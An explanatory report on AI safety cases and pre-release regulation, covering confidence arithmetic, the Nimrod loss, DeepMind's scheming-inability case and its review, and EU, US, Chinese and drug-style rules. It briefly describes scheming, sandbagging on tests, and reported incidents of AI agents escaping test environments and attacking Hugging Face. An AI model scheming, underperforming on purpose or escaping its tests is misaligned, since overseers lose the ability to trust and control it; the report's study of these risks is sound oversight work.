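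A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. It has to be specific so that the developer can act on it. For example, if a reviewer writes that the testers had a week and a real attacker would have a year, the developer can test for longer or explain why more time would make no difference. The developer can't act on a vague objection such as "the tests may be wrong".

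### An example: a filtered service

Suppose a developer wants to offer a model through a hosted service that filters requests and answers. The top claim of its safety case is that releasing the model this way does not materially help novices make a known biological weapon. The safety team divides this claim into three sub-claims and writes down how strongly it believes each one. The figures in this example are invented.

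| Sub-claim | Evidence | One defeater | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices can reach the model only through the filtered service | Security reviews, tests of access controls | Someone may steal the weights | 0.95 |
| The filters stop nearly all requests for dangerous help | Attempts by skilled testers to get past them | Attackers will have more time than the testers had | 0.90 |
| Whatever gets past the filters adds little to what novices can already find | Comparison of novices with and without the service | The volunteers may be less determined than an attacker | 0.90 |

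The inference is that a novice can get help from the model only through the service, that the service lets little help through, and that what gets through makes no real difference. This inference also has defeaters. For example, a novice might combine harmless-looking answers from this model with answers from another company's model, and gain more from the two together than from either alone.

The team can respond to a defeater by gathering more evidence, improving the safeguards or narrowing the claim. For example, if testers find a way past the filters and the engineers can't block it, the company might restrict the service to vetted customers, and the team would then have to rewrite the top claim to match. The team should record any remaining doubt in the file as a residual risk for the decision-maker to accept or refuse. The top claim does not cover experts, new pathogens or a release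 of the weights, each of which needs its own argument.

### How confident can anyone be in the whole?

The argument needs all three sub-claims to be true, so nobody should be more confident in it than in its least certain sub-claim. If the sub-claims are independent, meaning that learning whether one is true would not change confidence in the others, their probabilities multiply to give 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.7695, or about 0.77.

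If the sub-claims are not independent, the probability that they all hold depends on how often they are false together. For example, there might be 100 equally likely situations that the team cannot tell apart, with the first sub-claim false in 5 of them and the second and third each false in 10. If no two sub-claims are false in the same situation, at least one is false in 25 situations and all three hold in the other 75, which gives the lowest possible probability, 0.75. If one underlying problem tends to make several sub-claims false at once, all three hold in more situations, up to a maximum of 90.

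These numbers look more exact than they are. They leave out any doubt about the inference. If the team is only 0.90 sure that the three sub-claims are enough, the figure falls to about 0.69, again assuming independence. The result also depends on how many sub-claims the argument is divided into. Ten sub-claims at 0.97 each give 0.74, but an author who merged them into three and wrote 0.97 beside each out of habit would report 0.91 for the same argument.

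The 0.77 is the confidence that the argument holds. The top claim could still be true if the argument fails, for example because the filters leak but the model's answers are too unreliable to help anyone. The remaining 0.23 is therefore the chance that the argument fails, not the chance of an attack. But when the acceptable risk is tiny, being fairly sure of the argument isn't enough to show that the risk is low enough. Suppose the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack is negligible if the argument holds and one in a thousand if it doesn't. The overall chance is then about 0.23 × 0.001, or 0.00023, which is 2,300 times the limit in Buhl and colleagues' illustration.

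### Who writes it, and when

Buhl and colleagues suggest that a dedicated team inside the company should write the case, a separate internal team should review and approve it, and senior management should then decide. In some industries, a regulator approves the case and makes the decision. A British nuclear operator, for example, needs the regulator's approval of its safety case to get a licence. The team that writes the case should also say when its argument expires. In Buhl and colleagues' sketch, the developer allows for a year of expected improvement in the prompts and tools that people use with the model, and for a certain amount of further training. Once the model exceeds that allowance, the developer has to write a new case.

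Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering and law, think AI safety cases start too late. They say these cases mostly justify a finished model at the point of release, whereas engineers in older industries begin the case during design and keep it up to date until the system is retired. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that test flights without a crash would not be enough. They recommend that developers keep a hazard log, which is a running list of what could go wrong and who is dealing with it, and name a "risk owner" who decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

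AI developers could adopt both of these quite easily. The comparison with aircraft is less convincing, because an engineer can predict how a wing will behave far better than a developer can predict what a model will learn. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect many of the quantitative methods to transfer badly, and OpenAI has similar doubts about matching aviation's rigour.

### The risk of looking only for good news

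People whose job is to show that a system is safe may look mainly for evidence that it is. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists this confirmation bias among the main criticisms of safety cases, crediting a 2011 paper by Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016), Leveson observes that certifiers usually ask whether a system reduces the risk of specific losses to an acceptable level, but differ greatly in how they decide and what evidence they require.

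The bias might also spread to the regulator. In *NYTimes* (2014), a thread on the System Safety Mailing List, Andrew Rae summarised Leveson's view that a regulator who receives a safety case may adopt its authors' mindset, even though the regulator's job is to act as an adversary. Peter Ladkin, a professor at Bielefeld, asked in reply why the engineers who approve designs in civil aerospace don't suffer badly from the same bias. His challenge is fair, but those engineers can also rely on detailed design rules and decades of accident records, which AI reviewers lack.

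The standard example of what can go wrong with a safety case is the loss of Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review*, the report of an official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, attributed the fire to fuel that had leaked onto a hot pipe. That part of the fuselage had no automatic fire suppression, and the crew could not reach it.

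BAE Systems, the Nimrod's manufacturer, took nearly four years to produce the aircraft's safety case, finishing in March 2005 at a cost of more than £400,000, according to the passages of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The review's summary, which Parallel Project Training reproduces in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, criticises BAE for leaving 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the danger of fire around the hot pipe, was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the military's project team and the defence company QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had finished the job properly and that they could sign it off.

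Haddon-Cave (2017) writes in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the Nimrod safety case was signed off during a slide presentation. None of the crews or engineers at the aircraft's home base had helped to write the case, and very few knew it existed. BAE responded to the inquiry by saying that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined" (Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*).

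Confirmation bias explains part of this failure. According to the review, people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they had little reason to chase unanswered questions. But the fatal hazard was already in the file, marked as unresolved. A rule that nobody may sign while a serious hazard is open might have been enough to catch it, even if people still assumed the aircraft was safe, provided that someone outside BAE read the list.

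The accident is therefore weaker evidence against safety cases as such than it first appears. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the inquiry's conclusion that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases invaluable, but he complains that many had become "paper safety", long documents by outside consultants that reassured people without making anything safer. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes the same habit as a "paperwork culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe and spend little time making it safe.

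Haddon-Cave wanted the armed forces to write shorter cases themselves, with major input from the people who fly and maintain the equipment. He also found that auditors tended to check whether the authors had followed the process and seldom asked whether the argument was any good. Anthropic's yearly outside review has the same limitation because it covers only compliance. Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" to shift attention from assuming safety to managing danger, but Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence and other authorities considered risk cases and rejected them.

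Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reply to Leveson that some objections rest on false premises, such as the belief that engineers only ever write safety cases at the end of development, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible worry. Habli later co-wrote *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, which criticizes AI developers for mostly leaving the safety case until the end. The objection may therefore apply to the AI industry, even though he thought it unfair to older industries. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

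### Building doubt into the case

Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set out in 2021, is one way to counter confirmation bias. Its users check that the case's argument holds together, search for defeaters that would break it, and then assess whatever doubt remains. They aim for what Bloomfield and Rushby call indefeasible confidence, meaning that no credible doubt is left that could change the conclusion.

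In this method, each step should be deductive, meaning that the higher claim must be true if everything below it is true. To achieve this, authors usually have to add side-claims for things they had taken for granted, which turns possible flaws in the inference into claims that somebody has to support. In the filtered-service example, one side-claim would be that novices gain nothing important by combining this model's answers with other sources.

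Users of Assurance 2.0 also weigh evidence by asking how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a model fails a test for a dangerous ability, and a model without that ability would fail 95 per cent of the time. If a model with the ability would fail only 5 per cent of the time, the failure is 19 times as likely when the claim of inability is true, which is strong evidence. But if the test is so hard, or so easy for a model to recognise and fail on purpose, that a capable model would fail half the time, the ratio drops to 1.9 and the failure is weak evidence. The comparison makes the author consider how a dangerous model would have performed, which someone looking only for confirmation might not do.

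Safety case authors can still list only weak defeaters (reasons the argument might be wrong) and answer them all. Independent reviewers can search harder for strong ones because they have less to lose if the argument fails. They can form their own view of the risks before reading the developer's, and they can write a counter-case, a structured argument that the system is not safe enough. Leveson likewise recommends that reviewers try to show that a system is unsafe.

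### A case from Google DeepMind

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, which is when a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities needed to cause severe harm by scheming while in use inside the company. With this argument, DeepMind did not have to prove that the model had no such aims, which would have been harder.

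DeepMind first claimed that, under normal oversight, a scheming model would need both top human-level stealth and situational awareness (roughly, an understanding of what it is and the circumstances it is operating in). It then claimed that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have enough of at least one of these. It based the second claim on tests in which models attempted simplified tasks that stood in for the real abilities.

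The second step holds if the model lacks even one of the abilities, whereas the argument for the filtered service needed every sub-claim to hold. Evidence that one ability is missing can therefore support the step even if the evidence about the other is wrong. Suppose someone is 0.80 confident that the model lacks stealth and 0.80 confident that it lacks situational awareness. If the two judgements are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04, so confidence in the step is 0.96. If anything that fooled one set of tests would also fool the other, confidence stays at 0.80. Shared weaknesses therefore matter much more in this kind of argument than in one where every sub-claim must hold. When Barrett and colleagues examined the same two claims in August 2026, they gave high severity to the defeater that both relied on the same testing method.

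### What the outside reviewers found

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield, Campos Zabala and colleagues, April 2026) is an independent review of DeepMind's case. Six reviewers each worked on it about a day a week for three months. DeepMind clarified the case's top claim at the start and could comment on a draft, but was otherwise hardly involved.

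Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down their doubts, so that the group's discussion would not shape them. The team then examined the case's scope and logic, made its own model of the system, and worked out how an AI model used inside Google could cause severe harm. Some members weighed the evidence while others looked for counter-examples. Finally, the team wrote three counter-cases against DeepMind's reliance on tests, on human oversight, and on evidence about the model without evidence about the organisation running it.

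The reviewers had trouble assessing the top claim. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so they used their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion or more than 100 deaths in a single incident. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use by DeepMind's own staff or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Search. DeepMind expected its argument to cover the model's immediate successors for up to four months, but it gave no measurable condition that would end this coverage sooner. The argument also depended on the model lacking certain abilities, and DeepMind had commercial reasons to improve some of them, since a model that understands its situation and plans well is more useful.

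The reviewers challenged the first step by citing past accidents. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million within 45 minutes. Neither involved stealth. The CrowdStrike failure, which caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in Britain alone, weakens the claim that ordinary oversight prevents severe harm unless someone is exceptionally stealthy. Knight Capital is a poorer example because its losses fall below the reviewers' own threshold.

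On the second step, the reviewers judged that the test results moderately supported narrow claims about how Gemini 2.5 Pro performed on these tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The reviewers declined to express their judgments as probabilities because these would have been highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the main disagreement was about whether the tests measured the right thing. The two people who tried the formal weighing method found the exercise valuable but could not directly use its outputs.

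The reviewers also couldn't tell whether the case had played any part in the release of Gemini 2.5 or was just a piece of research. DeepMind's framework allows a model's external release only after an acceptable assessment against its capability thresholds, and the company cited the safety case in its public summary of the model. Both facts suggest that the case played a part. But the case was about internal use, and a later edition of the framework called the company's approach to misalignment exploratory. The reviewers came up with 14 possible reasons for publishing the case, from supporting a deployment decision to heading off regulation.

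This uncertainty about which decision the safety case supported affects how harshly to judge DeepMind, because the reviewers applied the standards of a deployment decision, which DeepMind may never have meant the case to meet. They also praised the case as unusually explicit compared with other public justifications. The uncertainty matters for release procedures too, because outsiders can't hold anyone to a document if they can't tell which decision it supported.

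The review is less conclusive as evidence for Assurance 2.0. Bloomfield helped to invent the method, and no other team reviewed the same case without it. The reviewers first read the case after a week of studying the method, and many of the doubts were already apparent then. Members with more experience of AI and safety assurance spotted more of them. Four person-months of work clearly produced useful criticism of a published case, but it is harder to say how much of that criticism came from the method and how much from having six capable people with no stake in the answer.

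### Does the person signing understand the case?

Even a good, well-reviewed safety case is of limited use if the executive who signs it can't follow it. Barrett and colleagues therefore proposed in August 2026 that decision-makers write a Personal Understanding Statement. This is a small safety case about the decision-maker, and its top claim is that they understand enough to make this particular decision.

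The decision-maker must show that they understand the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision and its consequences, and why the decision is framed this way. They should be able to reason through each of these, explain it in their own words, predict the effects of a change, challenge it, and say how to revise it. Proposed tests include defending the case without help from an AI tool and responding to a plausible but flawed argument written by an AI.

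A chief executive doesn't have to understand everything in a safety case. They may rely on someone else's understanding if they can say why that trust is justified and what part the other person's work plays in the argument. In the filtered-service example, an executive might not know how the security tests work, but should know that the filters would no longer protect anyone if thieves took the weights. The executive also lists what they don't understand and marks whether the decision depends on it. If it does, they must learn more, justify relying on someone else, or not decide. They also record any unease, even if it is vague, and look for its cause.

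Barrett and colleagues tried the idea in two exercises. In one, about a fictional robotics company, four people spent 12 weeks playing the parts of expert and decision-maker. The company wanted to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5, so the team began with DeepMind's safety case but found they could not rely on it. DeepMind had assumed Google's own oversight, which customers do not get with the model. The harm it considered was also far above the company's $10 million limit. The team narrowed the agent's use to product development, added controls, and ended up with the much less risky decision of whether to invest in those controls and gather evidence for a later deployment decision.

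For the other exercise, they chose the argument of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares' book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, to test the method under far greater uncertainty and higher stakes. They only sketched the documents a decision-maker would need. They concluded that the same framework could apply, with much more weight on theory and indirect evidence.

Barrett and colleagues designed tests of understanding for the robotics example but never tried this most important part on a decision-maker, so they don't know whether the tests are practical or can distinguish real understanding from a fluent performance. The team also could not assess how much doubt would remain, because there was no evidence yet for the new controls. Writing the statements did make team members admit to gaps in their understanding of a case they had built themselves. That is encouraging, but people who have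 spent 12 weeks on a case are not much like an executive who first sees it a few days before a launch.

In a large company, trust may also pass down a long chain, from the chief executive to the head of technology, the head of research, and finally the safety engineers. Barrett and colleagues leave open what would justify trust at each link and who should judge the decision-maker's answers. If the company's own safety staff judge them, they may have to tell their chief executive that he or she does not understand the model well enough to release it.

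## What must a developer show a regulator before release?

A developer releasing a frontier model in Europe or the United States has to produce documents, but it does not need a regulator's permission. A drug company does need permission, and so, in practice, does a company launching a chatbot for the Chinese public. People loosely call all of these "approval", but they involve four different powers.

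| Power | What it allows | Main examples |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving a document | The regulator reads the company's own account of the model and its safeguards | EU, California, New York, China |
| Auditing | The regulator or an outsider checks the company's records or tests its model | EU, Illinois |
| Stopping a release afterwards | The regulator has the company restrict or withdraw the product | EU, China, US drug law |
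| Licensing beforehand | The product stays off the market until the regulator says yes | US drug law and, in practice, China's public AI services |

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose the best evidence puts the chance that a model is dangerous at 10 per cent (the numbers here are invented). If a regulator must show that the model is probably dangerous to stop its release, the release will go ahead. But the developer won't be able to release the model if it first needs a licence that requires showing the chance is below 1 per cent.

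### The European code, step by step

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means large-scale harm from the abilities of the most advanced models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to meet these duties. Signing the code is voluntary, and the European Commission says most of the relevant companies have signed. Signing is not conclusive proof of compliance, and companies that don't sign still have the same legal duties.

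The developer starts with a framework that describes how it will assess risks and which ones it will accept. It must finalise this framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, and give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, an unredacted copy within five business days. Two weeks before release, the developer has probably seen most of its test results, so the deadline alone would not stop it from choosing criteria that the model happens to meet.

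For each model, staff then identify the risks. Four are compulsory:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

Staff must also look for other risks, such as major accidents or threats to democratic processes, and write scenarios of how each could come about.

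Next, developers analyse each risk. They gather information that doesn't depend on the model, such as past incidents and expert opinion, and test the model with methods that are at least state of the art. Some of this testing has to be open-ended, so that testers can find behaviour nobody thought to look for. Developers then estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, either as a number or in words such as "moderate".

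To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the developer compares it with tiers it defined in its framework. The tiers must be measurable and based on what models can do, and at least one must lie above the model's current level. Developers may use other criteria only for risks outside the compulsory four. OpenAI has no tiers for manipulation, one of those four risks, which seems to conflict with this rule.

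The developer also has to add a safety margin. Suppose a tier begins at 60 per cent on a set of laboratory-planning tasks, and the testers think their tests may have underestimated the model by 10 points and that better tools will soon add another 5. The company should then act as if the tier began at 45 per cent. The code contains no figure for the margin, so two careful companies could set quite different thresholds.

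The developer may release the model only if it judges every identified risk, and the overall risk, to be acceptable. If it judges any of these unacceptable, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the whole assessment.

### The Model Report

The developer explains its decision to the AI Office in a Safety and Security Model Report. The central part is a detailed justification for accepting the risks, with the conditions under which it would no longer hold and an account of how the company reached its decision. The report also covers:

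- how the developer built the model and intends it to behave, including the system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user types anything)
- the test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test
- the safeguards and their known limitations
- any available reports from independent testers, or the reason why no independent tester took part

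The random samples are a sensible precaution, because a company that picked its own examples could show the office only the transcripts in which the model behaved well.

The AI Office must have access to the report by the time the model goes on the market, with no redactions except those that national security law requires. If the office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company may send a shorter interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. The interim report must give the reasons for releasing the model but can leave out the full test results. The public could therefore be using a model for three weeks before the office can check the evidence for releasing it.

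The developer must update the report if something seriously undermines its justification, such as an incident or a new tool the model can use. If the developer changes the model in a way that calls for an update, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. It must also send a new report on its most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

Under the code, the company writes the criteria, applies them and approves the result. The AI Office reads the file and can challenge it, but the company doesn't have to wait for an answer before releasing the model.

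### What the AI Office has done with its powers

The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now demand information, ask for access to a model and test it, require a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. It can also request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission prefers to start with informal talks and use these powers if the talks are not enough.

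The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies in the EU. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

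Mondaq describes two sets of questions. One covered security, independent testing and how companies monitor their models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in the informal talks. A company can be fined for sending incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, and if its answers are insufficient, the AI Office can test the model itself. The Commission is building secure environments for these tests, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

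On 11 September, after the incidents in which AI agents escaped from tests, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with particular incidents. In October, several outlets reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. But in November Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Portuguese journalists that an investigation could still follow. She said the Commission had sent both companies more questions on 6 November.

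The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had changed since. Virkkunen said that the companies had filed incident reports but that these did not give a full picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that the Commission sometimes learned of incidents from the press, and that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

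Her second complaint points to a weakness in the code. Companies that sign it have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, and two days if the model seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. Both periods start when the company becomes aware of the model's involvement, so a developer that monitors its agents badly may report an incident long after it happens and still meet the deadline.

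It is also unclear whether the Act covers models still being tested. Some lawyers say it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model got out of the test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, this broad reading could lead to the first legal disputes between the Commission and the companies. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office has little power over testing, when the worst known incidents took place.

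### American laws and the White House accord

According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), California's Senate Bill 53 lets companies design their own safety practices but gives public bodies the means to check their claims. The companies hold much of the technical expertise, and lawmakers do not yet know which practices work. The law is also meant to produce evidence for better laws later.

Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must explain in it how they review their risk assessments and the adequacy of their safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model no later than its release. The law sets no level of risk at which a developer must hold a model back, and the state does not approve the report.

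Its main force comes from another rule, under which a large developer that fails to follow its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The attorney general can therefore enforce a promise that used to be voluntary, but has to bring a court case to do so, normally after the release. A million dollars is little to a company with billions in revenue, though the loss of trust from a public court case could hurt it more.

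Unfortunately, this gives companies a reason to promise less. Suppose one company writes that it will not release a model that scores above 50 per cent on a hacking test, and another writes that it will "take appropriate account" of the results. If both release a model that scores 55 per cent, the first has clearly broken its framework, but the state would struggle to prove that the second had.

New York came closer to regulating the release decision. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 barred developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would have judged the risk themselves, without needing a licence, and the state would have had to prove them wrong afterwards. The final amendments removed the ban and brought the law close to California's, requiring developers to publish frameworks and report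 safety incidents. Companies have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois's Senate Bill 315 adds audits. An auditor can check fairly easily whether a company kept specific promises. Checking whether those promises were enough to make the model safe takes much more technical skill, and the auditor must be willing to tell a paying client that its safety standard is wrong.

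The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is not enforceable in court and gives the government no power to stop a release. A company that breaks it risks mainly embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure. In November, Ziosi still described federal policymakers as grappling with the questions that California had begun to answer.

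### China's test before launch

China makes companies pass a numerical test before launch. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. It sends the results to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. Although this is legally a filing, it works much like a licence because companies wait for the authorities to accept it before they launch.

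*Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), a technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, gives the pass marks for the tests. It became the basis for a national standard that took effect in November 2025. The company may run the tests itself or hire someone else to run them.

| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark in the 2024 document |
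|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to general test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the service should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the service should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

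The company draws these questions from banks it must build beforehand. The general bank must have at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, with at least 50 on each kind of political or discriminatory content and at least 20 on each of the others. The two refusal banks must have at least 500 questions each. People must check one sample of 1,000 answers, and software must check other samples of the same size.

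The two refusal tests complement each other. A service that refused every question would get full marks on the 300 it should refuse but fail on the 300 it should answer, of which it may refuse no more than 15. The questions it should answer include some on China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a company can't pass by blocking every sensitive subject.

The samples are also large enough to separate good services from slightly worse ones. A service that gives acceptable answers 92 per cent of the time has about a 99 per cent chance of passing a random sample of 1,000 questions, while one that does so 88 per cent of the time has about a 3 per cent chance. The weak point is the question bank, because a company that writes easy questions will get a high score however carefully it samples them.

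Most of the 31 risks are unlike those in the European code. Eight concern content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the political system, separatism, terrorism and pornography. Nine concern discrimination, and the others cover commercial wrongs such as stealing trade secrets, violations of personal rights such as privacy, and unreliable answers. The 2024 document also tells companies to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves, or help make malware or biological weapons, but it sets no pass mark for these.

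A 90 per cent pass mark would make no sense for those dangers anyway. It allows 100 bad answers in 1,000, which may be tolerable for offensive remarks, but one complete set of instructions for a pathogen could be enough for an attacker. China's system shows that a government can make a numerical test a condition of launch, but it is weak evidence that such a test would work for catastrophic risks.

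### How a drug licence works

In the United States, a company that wants to sell a new drug first tests it in the laboratory and on animals, then on people, and finally applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The company must supply substantial evidence that the drug works and adequate tests of its safety. If the tests don't settle whether the drug is safe, the FDA can refuse the application for that reason alone, without having to show that the drug is dangerous.

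A drug company cannot start selling a drug until the FDA approves it, even if the agency misses its target date. The FDA aims to decide on a standard application within about ten months of accepting it for review, and on an urgent one within six. In Europe, by contrast, an AI developer that has submitted its Model Report can release the model even if nobody at the AI Office has looked at the report.

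American drug law used to work more like the European system for AI. Under the law of 1938, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. In 1960 Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative later found to cause severe birth defects. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, found the evidence inadequate and kept asking for more, which restarted the 60-day period each time. She continued despite pressure from Merrell until doctors abroad discovered the harm. In 1962 Congress changed the law so that a company can't sell a new drug until the FDA approves it.

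Kelsey's success is an argument for changing the default. Under the old law, protecting the public depended on one official repeatedly objecting under pressure. The new law lets a reviewer who is unsure, overworked or timid hold off on approving the drug.

A company can still start testing a new drug on people without the FDA's explicit approval. It may begin 30 days after it applies, unless the FDA orders it to wait. These tests involve a limited number of supervised volunteers, so a mistake harms fewer people than it would after the drug goes on sale.

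### Should frontier models need a licence?

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, argued for a licence in an interview with *The Guardian* on 3 November 2026. He wants companies to give an independent authority "very good statistical evidence" that a model does more good than harm before they release it. He said thalidomide had shown that releasing a product and suing afterwards "isn't the right way to do it", as quoted in Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*. Tom's Guide describes the authority as a federal agency, while Libnanews, a Lebanese news site, describes an international one.

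One of his reasons is that companies have an interest in the answer. Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’* reports his comparison to letting tobacco companies design the warnings on their own packets. His other main reason is that if an AI system takes over, "you don't get a second chance." A court can make a company pay for ordinary harm, but fines and lawsuits can't repair a disaster that neither the company nor its victims survive. Recalling a model also achieves little for a regulator once the developer has published the model's weights.

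A licence for public release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, however, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test. The FDA's control over drug trials is a better comparison for that case. A government that regulated AI the way the FDA regulates drugs would also have to decide which tests and internal uses of AI a company may begin without permission.

Hinton's demand for statistical evidence is hard to meet when the harm is very rare. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, researchers can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. In general, showing with that confidence that a rate is below 1 in *n* takes about 3 × *n* trials without a single case. Buhl and colleagues' illustration sets the limit for a model at less than one catastrophe in ten million years. Showing in this way that a model meets that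 limit would take about 30 million years of use without a catastrophe. An AI licence would therefore have to rest largely on arguments of the kind found in safety cases, which would leave more to the regulator's judgement and give the applicant more room to persuade.

A drug also has a stated use and dose, whereas people use a general-purpose model for thousands of tasks, and the model can gain new tools after release. Libnanews makes this point and concludes that the file would have to specify the uses and conditions that the assessors examined. The licence would cover only those uses, and the developer would need some way to keep customers within them.

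#### Speed

Anthropic's 2025 policy required a new round of testing after six months of improvements in technique. With a ten-month review, a model could be out of date before its release. During the review, the public would also go without the model's benefits, including fixes for weaknesses in the older model they were still using.

A licensing authority could reduce the delay by reviewing only models that add risk. The European code already has a lighter process for a model that scores no higher than a fully assessed one, provided there is no other reason to think it riskier. Limiting review this way would speed up most releases but not the most important ones, since a frontier developer's main product usually scores higher than the last one.

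#### Expertise

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by Pour Demain that found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate for the enforcement work ahead. Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Licensing would probably require more staff, because the office would have to decide every application, whereas it can now choose which files to read closely.

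Putting the burden of proof on the applicant helps a little, because the regulator can refuse an unconvincing case without having to discover what is wrong with the model. But its staff must still be able to tell a weak case from a strong one, or they will approve whatever is best written or refuse everything.

#### Capture

Regulators can also come to serve the industry they supervise, which is known as capture. Few people have the relevant expertise, and they move between employers. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Another writer has gone to the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53. These moves are not improper, but an official who may later want a job at a company has a reason not to offend it.

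A licence can also protect large companies from smaller ones. Financial Express' *‘Same as pharma’* reports an earlier podcast in which Hinton said that getting a drug past the FDA takes about a billion dollars' worth of work. OpenAI could afford that, but a university or a new company probably could not, so established developers would face less competition. Still, the risk that developers will influence a regulator is a weak argument for leaving the decision to them, because they have a stronger interest in the outcome than the regulator does.

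These objections are much weaker against a narrower licence. A government could require permission only to publish the weights of models above some capability threshold, and rely on reports and recalls for hosted services. Mistakes about published weights are the hardest to undo, and regulators would have far fewer applications to review. But someone would first have to determine which models are above the threshold, and developers currently run most of the tests that measure this.

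## Does a fixed order of steps weaken persuasive advocates?

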